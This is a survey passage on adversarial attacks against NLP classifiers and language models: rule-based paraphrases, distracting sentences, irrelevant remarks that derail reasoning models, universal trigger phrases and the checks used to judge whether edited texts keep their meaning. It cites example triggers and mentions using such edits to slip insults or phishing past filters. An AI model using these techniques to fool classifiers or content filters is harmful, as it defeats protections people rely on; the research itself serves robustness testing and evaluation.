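Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) turned paraphrases into reusable rules in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*. As Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, the method generates paraphrases of an input until one changes the model's answer or the similarity to the original falls too low. It then turns the change into a general rule, such as replacing "what" before a noun with "which". It discards rules that fail to preserve meaning and picks a small set that together cause as many errors as possible. A person then decides which of these rules reveal real bugs.

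Rules give the tester more control than free paraphrasing, because one person can inspect a rule that applies to thousands of inputs. For example, a rule that replaces "What" with "Which" turns "What city hosted the games?" into "Which city hosted the games?", which has the same answer. But rules capture only small, local changes, and even a good rule has exceptions. This one also turns "What time is it?" into "Which time is it?", which hardly anyone would write.

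Style transfer rewrites a text in another register, such as a more formal or more polite one. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" might become "watching a kid suffer is no fun". Iyyer and colleagues noted that the style-transfer systems of their time did not necessarily try to preserve meaning. In sentiment tasks, changing the style can also change the correct label, since a politer version of an angry complaint may be less negative. The method is safer for tasks such as sorting articles by topic, where tone has little effect on the label.

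A large language model can do any of this rewriting from a written instruction. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B to replace exactly two words in each text so that it became harder to translate. On a five-point scale, people rated the results 3.8 for grammar and 4.0 for plausibility, compared with 4.0 and 4.4 for the originals. Those ratings are far better than most word-substitution attacks achieve, and the method didn't require training a paraphrase network. But the model may change the meaning even when instructed to keep it, so the tester still has to check the results.

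Rewriting whole sentences usually fools models less often than substituting words. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested Bangla sentiment classifiers that they had already trained on adversarial texts. Paraphrasing had a success rate of 15.3% and back-translation 21.5%, while TextFooler reached 32.1% and BAE 54.2%. They attribute the difference to the need to regenerate a fluent and faithful sentence. Another likely reason is that their paraphrase attack makes one attempt per text, whereas TextFooler and BAE keep searching. They propose sampling several paraphrases in future. They did not have people check whether the altered texts kept their meaning, so some of BAE's lead may come from invalid texts.

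### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided paraphrasing because it was hard to do reliably at the time. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. They left the question and the original text unchanged and added one sentence to the end of the paragraph. The added sentence resembles an answer to the question but is about something else.

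Their method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. It changes the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
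3. It combines the two by rule into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

AddSent then tries the surviving versions on the target model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

Answers in SQuAD get an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If $P$ is the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the model found, then

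$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Across sixteen models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. When Jia and Liang added one approved sentence at random, without consulting the model, the average still fell to about 47%. Most of the drop therefore came from adding this kind of sentence rather than from choosing the one that lowered a model's score most.

People were much less affected than the models. Their score fell from 92.6% to 89.2% when one random sentence was added. It fell to 79.5% when the worst of up to five versions counted, but people make occasional mistakes anyway, and taking the worst of five makes those mistakes more likely to count. When people answered wrongly, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang examined closely.

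They also checked 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model. Only one contradicted the correct answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had small grammatical mistakes, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." No paraphrase method covered here controls meaning as well, though this method depended on paying people to edit and filter the sentences. The added sentences are often out of place. A paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks that ends with a player's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" would puzzle an attentive reader, even one who still answers correctly.

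Paraphrases test for what Jia and Liang call oversensitivity, in which a model reacts to a change that doesn't matter. Distractors test for overstability, in which it overlooks a difference that does matter, such as the one between ABC and NBC. A model can have both weaknesses.

AddAny, a version that doesn't require fluency, searches for ten words in any order that make a model fail. It cut the average score of four models to 6.7%, but its word sequences were much less effective against models other than their target. Sequences that reduced one model to 7.6% left the other three between 54% and 61%. Fluent sentences chosen against the same model reduced it to 27.3% and the others to between 33% and 40%. The fluent sentences were therefore less effective against their target, but they exposed a weakness that the models shared.

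### Irrelevant remarks in mathematics problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to arithmetic. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They called the result GSM-NoOp, after the programmers' term for an instruction that does nothing.

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model that could solve the ordinary problems reasonably well:

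| Model | Accuracy without the clause | Accuracy with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

All of these models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's models would do. Even in 2024, o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, lost about half as much as GPT-4o.

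Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved versions of the same problem, with different numbers and without the extra clause. This made hardly any difference for several models, although some that were weaker on the ordinary problems improved a lot.

The drop reflects the models' mistakes only where the added clauses really are irrelevant. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview used last year's prices and answered $261.90, which is clearly wrong. Another problem gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Some people would probably do the same, because the word "if" suggests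 that the donation matters and school problems rarely contain irrelevant facts. A test with human solvers, like Jia and Liang's, would show how many of the errors come from ambiguous questions.

A remark unrelated to the problem avoids this ambiguity. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for such remarks with a method called CatAttack. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so they ran the search on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried the results on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. GPT-4o proposed text to add to a problem, V3 answered, and a third model judged the answer. If the answer was right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times.

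The search led V3 to a wrong answer on 574 of 1,618 problems, or 35%, and R1 also got 114 of those edited problems wrong. When people checked the edited problems, only 60% still had their original meaning, and the model had answered about 80% of those incorrectly. So about half of the apparent successes against R1 were genuine, even though GPT-4o was told to leave the problem unchanged and to criticise its own edits.

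Rajeev and colleagues picked out three remarks that were not tied to a particular problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

Rajeev and colleagues added each of the three remarks to 225 new problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. They describe this as a threefold increase, but the higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three remarks leads to a wrong answer. If the lower figures are error rates for a single attempt, three independent attempts without any remarks would give at least one wrong answer on about 4.4% and 8.2% of problems.

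Errors on the same problem are not independent, so chance probably explains less than that, and some remarks had an effect on their own. The advice about saving multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the question about 175 doubled it. The famous remark about cats left R1's error rate unchanged and raised the smaller model's by only a quarter, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. The numbers are also small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is three or four.

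The question about 175 is the most misleading of the three because it suggests an answer. In one geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1's reasoning became confused, and it wrote that the problem seemed to hint at 175 and gave that as its answer. Someone told to solve the problem would know that the hint is not evidence, so the text is valid, but it tests whether a model resists suggestion more than whether it ignores irrelevant facts.

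The remarks also made some answers longer. With a remark added, 16.2% of R1's responses and 9.9% of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than twice as long as before. Some of these responses would have been that much longer even without the remark, because a reasoning model's answers vary in length between runs.

In these experiments, the distractors closest to the subject of the problem harmed performance most, but they were also the most likely to change the question. Remarks about cats are much less likely to change it, but they had little effect.

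### One phrase for many inputs

CatAttack's remarks belong to an older family of attacks that look for one phrase to use on any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, call such a phrase a universal trigger. If $D$ is a set of texts, $f$ the target model, $\hat{y}$ the wrong label that the attacker wants and $L$ a measure of how far the model is from giving it, the trigger is

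$$t^* = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[L(f(t;x), \hat{y})\big]$$

where $t;x$ is the phrase followed by the text. The search needs white-box access. It starts with any phrase and uses the model's gradients, averaged over many texts, to find replacement words that bring the wrong label closer. The work is all done in advance, and afterwards anyone can paste the phrase in front of a new text without querying the model at all.

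On SNLI, triggers cut accuracy on pairs labelled "entailment" from 89.94% to 0.55%. They also worked on models other than the one used in the search. But because the method updates each word separately, it produces phrases that any reader would notice, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which made a sentiment classifier label a glowing review as negative.

Arockiaraj and colleagues tried to make the phrases grammatical. They kept Wallace and colleagues' method for finding candidate words but allowed only three-word phrases that followed common patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. A beam search kept the five best partial phrases. To choose among them, it maximised

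$$\text{classifier loss} - 0.00005 \times \text{perplexity} + 5$$

where the loss is high when the classifier is far from the correct label, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, supplies the perplexity. The penalty is very light. The classifier loss ranged from 0 to 5, and raising the perplexity by 1,000 costs only 0.05. It can rule out complete gibberish, but the word patterns probably do more to make a phrase read naturally.

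On SST, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.04 on positive reviews and from 0.89 to 0.12 on negative ones. Without the fluency rules, the same search lowered accuracy to 0.09 on both, so the rules barely weakened the attack. Song and colleagues had already produced natural triggers in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), using a network that generates the whole phrase at once.

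The new phrases express opinions of their own. The trigger for positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and one for negative reviews was "wondrously radiant vitality". A film review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then praises the film contradicts itself, so its correct label is no longer obvious. Even "bad bad bad", which Arockiaraj and colleagues wrote by hand, lowered accuracy to 0.38. They report no test of how people would label the combined texts. These fluent triggers are therefore weaker evidence of a classifier's error than "zoning tapping fiennes", which is gibberish but expresses no opinion about the film, so a classifier that changes its answer in response is clearly wrong.

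The same doubt applies to their defence. For 100 rounds, they searched for new triggers and retrained the classifier on texts containing them. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.48 according to their abstract, but from 0.03 to 0.49 according to their results table. Accuracy on unedited reviews did not fall. But if some triggers really change the sentiment, the classifier has partly learned to ignore strong opinions at the start of a review.

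### Making a text harder to translate

Translation has no labels to change, so an attack needs another measure of failure. Kalikman and colleagues used Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well translation systems will translate it. Because Sentinel is a neural network, its gradients show which word changes should make the text harder to translate.

Following those gradients alone produces nonsense, so one version of their method works in two phases. One example started with "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first phase made the sentence as difficult as possible and produced "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today." The second phase swapped words to lower the perplexity and produced "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

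Three systems translated 200 such texts into five languages, and xCOMET, a model that rates translations from 0 to 1, scored the results. The average score fell from 0.93 for the original texts to 0.82. Automatic paraphrasing lowered it to 0.88, and Qwen's two-word replacements lowered it to 0.86. The score for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three systems, fell by 0.11, nearly as much as the score for the weakest.

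Human ratings showed a smaller effect. On 25 texts translated by the weakest system, average quality fell from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5, and the margins of error overlap. Translations of the paraphrases and of Qwen's versions scored 3.9, no worse than translations of the originals.

These are not adversarial texts in the usual sense, because a sentence about Marta at the market needs a different translation from one about the Iraq Study Group. Kalikman and colleagues wanted harder material for comparing translation systems, so the new text doesn't have to keep the original meaning, but it does have to mean something. Another version of the method, which replaces only whole words, produced "it was my cable to assist you today", and one system translated "cable" into Czech as "telegram". It is hard to say what the correct translation would be.

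Low perplexity did not make the texts fluent either. The two-phase version left average perplexity almost unchanged, at 68.5 compared with 69.3 for the originals, but people's ratings for grammar dropped from 4.0 to 2.4. The whole-word version had a perplexity of 224.9, more than three times as high, but people rated its grammar slightly better, at 2.9.

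## Checking meaning and grammar with software

A search for adversarial text can produce thousands of candidates for a single input, too many for people to read, so software has to discard most of them. Testers usually start with checks that take little computation, such as tagging parts of speech, before querying a large language model, which takes much more. Any check can pass a text that has lost its original meaning, which inflates the attack success rate. It can also reject a good paraphrase, which makes the target model look more robust than it is.

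### Parts of speech and grammar

A part-of-speech check rejects a swap if the new word and the old one have different tags. It needs no threshold, but it can have exceptions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, note that TextFooler lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which would explain how "biking" became "motorcycle". Broad tags also miss errors of form, since "compare" and "compares" are both verbs. Even finer tags can't be used to detect a change in meaning, such as from "winter" to "summer".

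A grammar checker catches some of what the tags miss. The usual choice is LanguageTool, a free proofreading program with thousands of handwritten rules for English. Testers compare its error counts for the two versions and reject an edit that adds errors. (Counting errors in the edited text alone would penalise edits for the original writer's mistakes.)

Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler added grammatical errors in 50% of its edits, and GeneticAttack in 32%. Their abstract gives 38%, which matches TextFooler's average over the five datasets in their results table. The figures for individual datasets range from 20.1% on MultiNLI to 61.2% on Yelp. Many of the errors were ones people rarely make, such as "they don't really want to knew". LanguageTool found 294 cases of "a" before a plural in 3,115 edited texts, compared with 20 in the originals.

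LanguageTool also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and changed the verb forms using a rule that always breaks the grammar. They broke an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item.

### Perplexity

Perplexity gives a graded score where a grammar checker looks for known mistakes. A language model reads the text from left to right and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

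$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05. Their product is 0.00025, and the fourth root of 1/0.00025 gives a perplexity of about 8. If a swap turns the 0.1 into 0.001 and leaves the other probabilities alone, the perplexity rises to about 25. (In practice a swap also changes the probabilities of the tokens after it.)

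The same swap would barely change the perplexity of a longer text. Making one token a hundred times less likely multiplies the perplexity of a text of $N$ tokens by $100^{1/N}$, which is 3.2 for four tokens but only 1.05 for a hundred. One remedy is to apply the limit to the replaced word instead of the whole text. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) rejects any swap that lowers the word's log-probability by 2.0 or more. With natural logarithms, the new word must be at least 14% as likely as the old one. In the swap from 0.1 to 0.001, the new word is only 1% as likely, so the swap fails in a text of any length.

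Raw perplexities also vary too much for one fixed limit, so it is safer to compare each edited text with its original. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, the average perplexity of the questions from one token-swapping attack ranged from 57 to 13,379, depending on the dataset and the target model. A few bizarre sentences can dominate such an average, which is why *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports the median.

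A fluent change of meaning, such as "a winter's day" for "a summer's day", can pass any perplexity limit. So can some errors that a reader would notice at once. One of Sharma and colleagues' attacks leaves the question intact and adds up to three stray tokens at the end, such as "A" or "(a". In 13 of 15 tests, the resulting questions had a lower average perplexity than those that a language model had rewritten in full sentences.

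### Similarity of words

A check on word vectors requires the cosine similarity of the old and new words to exceed a threshold. Chiang and Lee measured how well this separates real synonyms from bad replacements, using counter-fitted vectors and the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News. They counted a replacement as good if WordNet lists it as a synonym for the sense the word has in that sentence. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what guessing would give:

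| Real synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for a different sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Counter-fitting works because antonyms are easy to exclude. Wrong senses are much harder to exclude because a word has the same vector in every sentence. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in some uses, but not in "I highly recommend it". The problem is common in attacks that take synonyms from WordNet without choosing a sense. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced, 75.4% received a synonym for a different sense and only 20.2% received one for the right sense. For example, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and "blood" became "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist analysing a man's blood.

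The last score is below 0.5 because other forms of a word tend to lie closer to it than its synonyms do. Raising the threshold therefore removes "commend" before "recommends".

### Similarity of sentences

Sentence encoders are meant to catch what word vectors miss, but they are poor at noticing a single changed word. A simplified encoder shows why. Suppose it averages the vectors of the $n$ words in a sentence, that each vector has length 1, and that different words' vectors are at right angles. Replace one word with another whose cosine similarity to it is $\rho$, and keep the new vector at right angles to the rest. The two sentences then have a similarity of

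$$\cos\theta = \frac{n - 1 + \rho}{n}$$

In a twenty-word sentence, an unrelated replacement ($\rho = 0$) gives 0.95. In ordinary vectors, two antonyms might have a similarity of 0.6, which gives 0.98. Even a vector pointing in exactly the opposite direction gives 0.90.

Real encoders are more sophisticated than this, but they have the same weakness. In an example from Morris, the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side" implies "Two men are sitting down". Changing the second sentence to "Two women are standing down" leaves its similarity to the original at 0.93. The classifier correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction, but an attack with a similarity threshold of 0.9 would count this as an error. Morris calls such texts second-order adversarial examples because they fool the model that does the checking.

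To see how common they might be, he attacked the encoder directly, replacing at least three words with antonyms while keeping the similarity above a threshold. He also ran an ordinary synonym attack on classifiers, using the same encoder to check similarity. The synonym attack succeeded over twice as often, and he concluded that most published adversarial texts may expose real errors by the target model. But he counted every success of the synonym attack as a real error, and some of its synonyms, which came from WordNet, probably had the wrong sense.

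Chiang and Lee tested the encoder by replacing one to ten words at the positions that TextFooler had edited. Sentences with antonyms scored about as high as sentences with synonyms. Even substituting random common words usually left the similarity above 0.80, while the minimum similarity in many attacks is only about 0.85 or lower.

Copying a threshold from another paper is risky because the details of the check differ:

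- TextFooler compares a window of 15 words around each swap, so that one word counts for more in a long review. Other attacks compare whole texts.
- BAE compares each version with the one before the latest swap, not with the original.
- TextFooler's official limit of 0.841 refers to angular similarity, $1 - \theta/\pi$. As Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out, this corresponds to a cosine of 0.878.

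A high threshold for sentence similarity doesn't replace a check on individual words. BAE requires a sentence similarity of 0.936 but doesn't compare word vectors. When Hauser and colleagues asked people whether BAE's word swaps preserved the meaning, the average answer was 1.85 out of 7. TextFooler has a lower sentence threshold but also checks word vectors, and its swaps averaged 3.47.

### What stricter limits did to TextFooler

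Morris and colleagues used people's judgments to set the thresholds. They started with the published versions of TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Crowdworkers compared original and edited texts and rated whether the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). The gap between the attacks is hard to interpret because TextFooler attacked BERT on three sets of reviews, while GeneticAttack attacked an older kind of network on IMDB alone.

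Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings for TextFooler, 0.91 on film reviews and 0.86 on SNLI, on a scale where 1 means "similar" and 0 "dissimilar". Morris and colleagues attribute such ratings to the question raters were asked, because people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words, even if the few different words change the meaning.

They then looked for thresholds at which people would agree that the meaning had survived. Ratings of word pairs led them to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. With that fixed, they generated edits at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and found that raters agreed on average at 0.98. The sentence encoder was a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, so the figure may not suit other encoders. (Chiang and Lee list the same 0.98 under the Universal Sentence Encoder, which is the one TextFooler uses.)

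TFAdjusted is TextFooler's search with these two limits and LanguageTool added. Its edits scored 4.18 for meaning on short film reviews, 4.06 on IMDB and 3.94 on Yelp. The attack success rate collapsed. The table also gives the results of removing one check at a time, all as percentages:

| Checks | Short film reviews | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler as published | 86.6 | 85.0 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
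| TFAdjusted | 10.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Without the grammar check | 11.6 | 15.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Without the sentence threshold | 28.7 | 45.0 | 22.9 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Without the word threshold | 52.9 | 87.1 | 74.6 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

The word-vector threshold matters most. Removing it raises the attack success rate by 42 to 73 percentage points, while removing the grammar check raises it by less than two.

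Morris and colleagues report that none of TFAdjusted's edits added a grammatical error that LanguageTool could detect, but the tool can miss errors. Because the word threshold is so high, the attack often replaces a word with another form of it, as when "film" became "films" in the soundtrack review. Some of these edits are plainly ungrammatical. Chiang and Lee quote a news item in which the "world oil market" became the "world oil marketed".

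In a small reader test, people saw a mix of original and edited film reviews and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's edits and 58.8% with TFAdjusted's. A score of 50% would mean they could not tell. In the detailed counts for TextFooler, readers suspected 57% of the edited reviews and 18.6% of the originals. If readers suspected originals equally often in the TFAdjusted test, they suspected about 36% of its edited reviews.

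### Robust models or overly strict limits

The fall from 86.6% to 10.6% could mean that BERT was more robust than the original attacks suggested. Morris and colleagues conclude from it that models are relatively robust to synonym substitution when the edits have to preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues argue the same from a different calculation. People gave 24% of TextFooler's swaps an average rating above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning survived. If a text is acceptable only when all its swaps are, and the swaps are independent, a text with three swaps has a $0.24^3$ or 1.4% chance of being acceptable. Applying this to the actual numbers of swaps, they estimate that 96% to 99% of successful edits from four attacks fail to preserve the meaning.

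That is a stricter standard than validity, and more edits pass when people only have to label the text. In *Double Perturbation*, readers gave the same sentiment label before and after a synonym swap for 85% of original texts and 71% of texts that the attack had already edited. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small check on financial news, in which 59% of one attack's texts and 50% of another's still had the correct label. It adds that such rates vary widely because there are no standard settings for measuring them.

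The strict thresholds also exclude legitimate edits. Hauser and colleagues criticise the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 because their raters accepted some swaps with lower scores. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attacks. In one, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which reverses the meaning, and the strict thresholds rightly block it. In another, it changed "passable" to "presentable" in "this could be a passable date film", and BERT's label went from negative to positive. Most readers would probably give both versions the same label, but the thresholds block this edit too.

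So most of the fall probably comes from removing bad edits, but BERT could fail more than 10.6% of the time. TextFooler stops at the first edit that flips the label, so if that edit is invalid, it may miss a valid one. A better search, or one that could paraphrase, might also succeed more often.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, doubt that any fixed filter can tell which edited texts are valid. They note that writing "takke" for "take" preserves the meaning and resembles what real users type, yet a perplexity or similarity limit might reject the text. People who checked the output of three attacks judged only 20% to 31.5% of the texts valid. The researchers then sorted edited texts into five levels by sentence similarity, grammatical errors or perplexity. None of these rankings consistently followed human judgments of validity,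 and measuring how much of the text had changed worked better.

They therefore propose testing a model at several degrees of change and giving the most weight to the smallest. This is sensible for an average, but it can't show that an individual text has kept its meaning. In one of their examples, an attack turns "I love the way" into "I hate the way", and that one word changes the correct label. The measure also works poorly for paraphrases, since a good paraphrase may change most of the words.

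### Names, word forms and foreign words

Some bad edits follow patterns regular enough for narrower rules to catch. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, an ALTA workshop paper, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) examined 1,800 of TextFooler's edits to customer reviews. They found 598 with a word form that didn't match the original's, 100 with an altered name and 22 with a foreign word. One reviewer had imported cables "from the us and china", and TextFooler changed this to "from the us and porcelain". Another edit replaced "bill" with "lois", French for "laws".

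Three rules added to TextFooler restrict the word changes it can make. The first uses a name-recognition program to block changes to the names of people, places and organisations. The second requires the new word to have a grammatical form that the original could take, and the third uses language detection to reject words that aren't English. The rules were applied to the 449 edits that people had rated worst, those scoring 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 (very close to the original) to 5 (very different). New ratings were better for 247 of them, and the average over all 1,800 texts improved from 2.82 to 2.54.

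The rules take little effort to apply and are clearly worth having, but these figures probably overstate their effect. The ratings were noisy, with all three raters agreeing on only 7% of the texts that all three saw, so texts chosen for their bad ratings would tend to get better ones the second time even without any changes. The new average also uses the new text only where it scored better and the old text otherwise, so it could not have got worse. Of the three kinds of edit, only altered names had a statistically significant link with the ratings.

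### Asking a language model

A tester can ask a large language model directly whether the correct answer is still the same after an edit, as Thakur and colleagues did. The other checks only approximate this judgment. A tester can also apply Sharma and colleagues' stricter test by asking the model whether each version entails the other. Both questions have yes-or-no answers, so there is no similarity threshold to tune.

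Cost limits where a tester can use such a judge. For attacks that try thousands of candidates, Sharma and colleagues used cosine similarity during the search and then used the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to check the final texts.

Two people repeated the judge's work on 150 examples. Sharma and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

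$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judge's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other. For example, if the judge and a person each accepted 80% of the texts, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.68 would mean that they actually agreed on about 90%.

People disagree with one another too. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) used language models to judge edited dialogue replies, summaries and questions, and had PhD students check the verdicts. The highest agreement between any two students was 77%, and the models' agreement with the students was close to that. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that older automatic measures match human judgments of adversarial text poorly, and relies on two linguists instead.

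Even a judge that is right about 90% of the texts it passes can leave many invalid texts among an attack's successes. In an invented example, a judge passes 100 edited questions, 10 of which have changed in meaning. If the target model errs on 10% of the valid questions and gives a different answer to 60% of the changed ones, the attack records 9 real successes and 6 false ones, so 40% of its successes are invalid. The problem gets worse when the search uses the judge's verdict as feedback, as one of Sharma and colleagues' attacks does, because the search can then adapt to what the judge wrongly accepts.

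Some of the published example attacks look like such mistakes. In one, "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" becomes "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?", which adds a condition. In another, a question about the total number of shares becomes one about "the total number per share". The new question doesn't make sense, so the target model's reply that it can't answer seems reasonable.

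Chiang and Lee recommend testing any checking model on abnormal sentences before relying on it. A tester using a language model as a judge could start with antonym swaps and added conditions, where the right verdict is already known.

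## Checking the text with human readers

All of these checks are substitutes for asking people, which is slower but measures validity and suspicion directly. Researchers disagree about whether suspicion matters. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that an attacker often has no reason to hide an edit. Someone who wants to get an insult past a content filter needs the filter to accept it and readers to understand it, but loses nothing if readers notice that the wording is odd. Chen and colleagues therefore care most about fooling the model, keeping the message and using few queries, and treat fluency and small edits as secondary.

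In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy start from attacks that have to fool a person as well as a model. For example, a phishing email that gets past the spam filter still fails if the recipient finds it strange. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras make the same point about fake reviews and note that security courses teach people to look for bad writing.

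Each side is right about its own examples, and they disagree less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that different threats call for different criteria. Testing a classifier doesn't require deceiving anyone, so readers' suspicion matters there only as a sign that real users are unlikely to write such a sentence.

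Validity matters in every case, because an attacker also has no use for an edited insult that is no longer insulting. Chen and colleagues had people score whether edited texts kept their message, with a maximum score of 2. TextFooler scored 1.71 on fake reviews and 0.87 on abusive comments, while BERT-Attack scored 0.45 and 0.35. Crude misspellings scored higher than either method.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

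Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, short reviews of films, and Yelp, using texts of at most 50 words. Each of their 378 participants read five edited texts shuffled with five unrelated originals. For each text, they chose a sentiment label, judged the grammar and how clear the meaning was, and said whether they thought a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more edited texts, first alone and later beside the originals.

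| Attack | Given the right label | Judged computer-altered | Clarity of meaning (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 |
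| All edited texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 |

(FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack, IGA is another genetic attack, and Kuleshov is an early greedy one.)

BAE and CLARE take their words from a masked language model. Their texts raised less suspicion than most, but readers labeled them correctly barely more often than they would have by guessing. CLARE also had the best perplexity and grammar scores in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, so an attack can score well on fluency and still often change the correct label. The particle-swarm attack takes its words from HowNet, which gave such high success rates against BERT. Its figure of 63.5% suggests that bad synonyms caused a good part of that success.

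Dyrmishi and colleagues say that readers would put 28% of the edited texts in a different class from the original. Some of that is ordinary human error, since readers also mislabelled 11% of the originals. Suppose that each edit either leaves the sentiment alone or reverses it, and that readers make mistakes on edited texts as often as on originals. If $v$ is the share of edits that leave the sentiment alone, then

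$$0.719 = 0.888\,v + 0.112\,(1 - v)$$

which gives $v = 0.78$, so about 22% of the edits reversed the sentiment. If the damaged texts were instead so muddled that readers had to guess, the same calculation with 0.5 in place of 0.112 puts the damaged share at about 44%.

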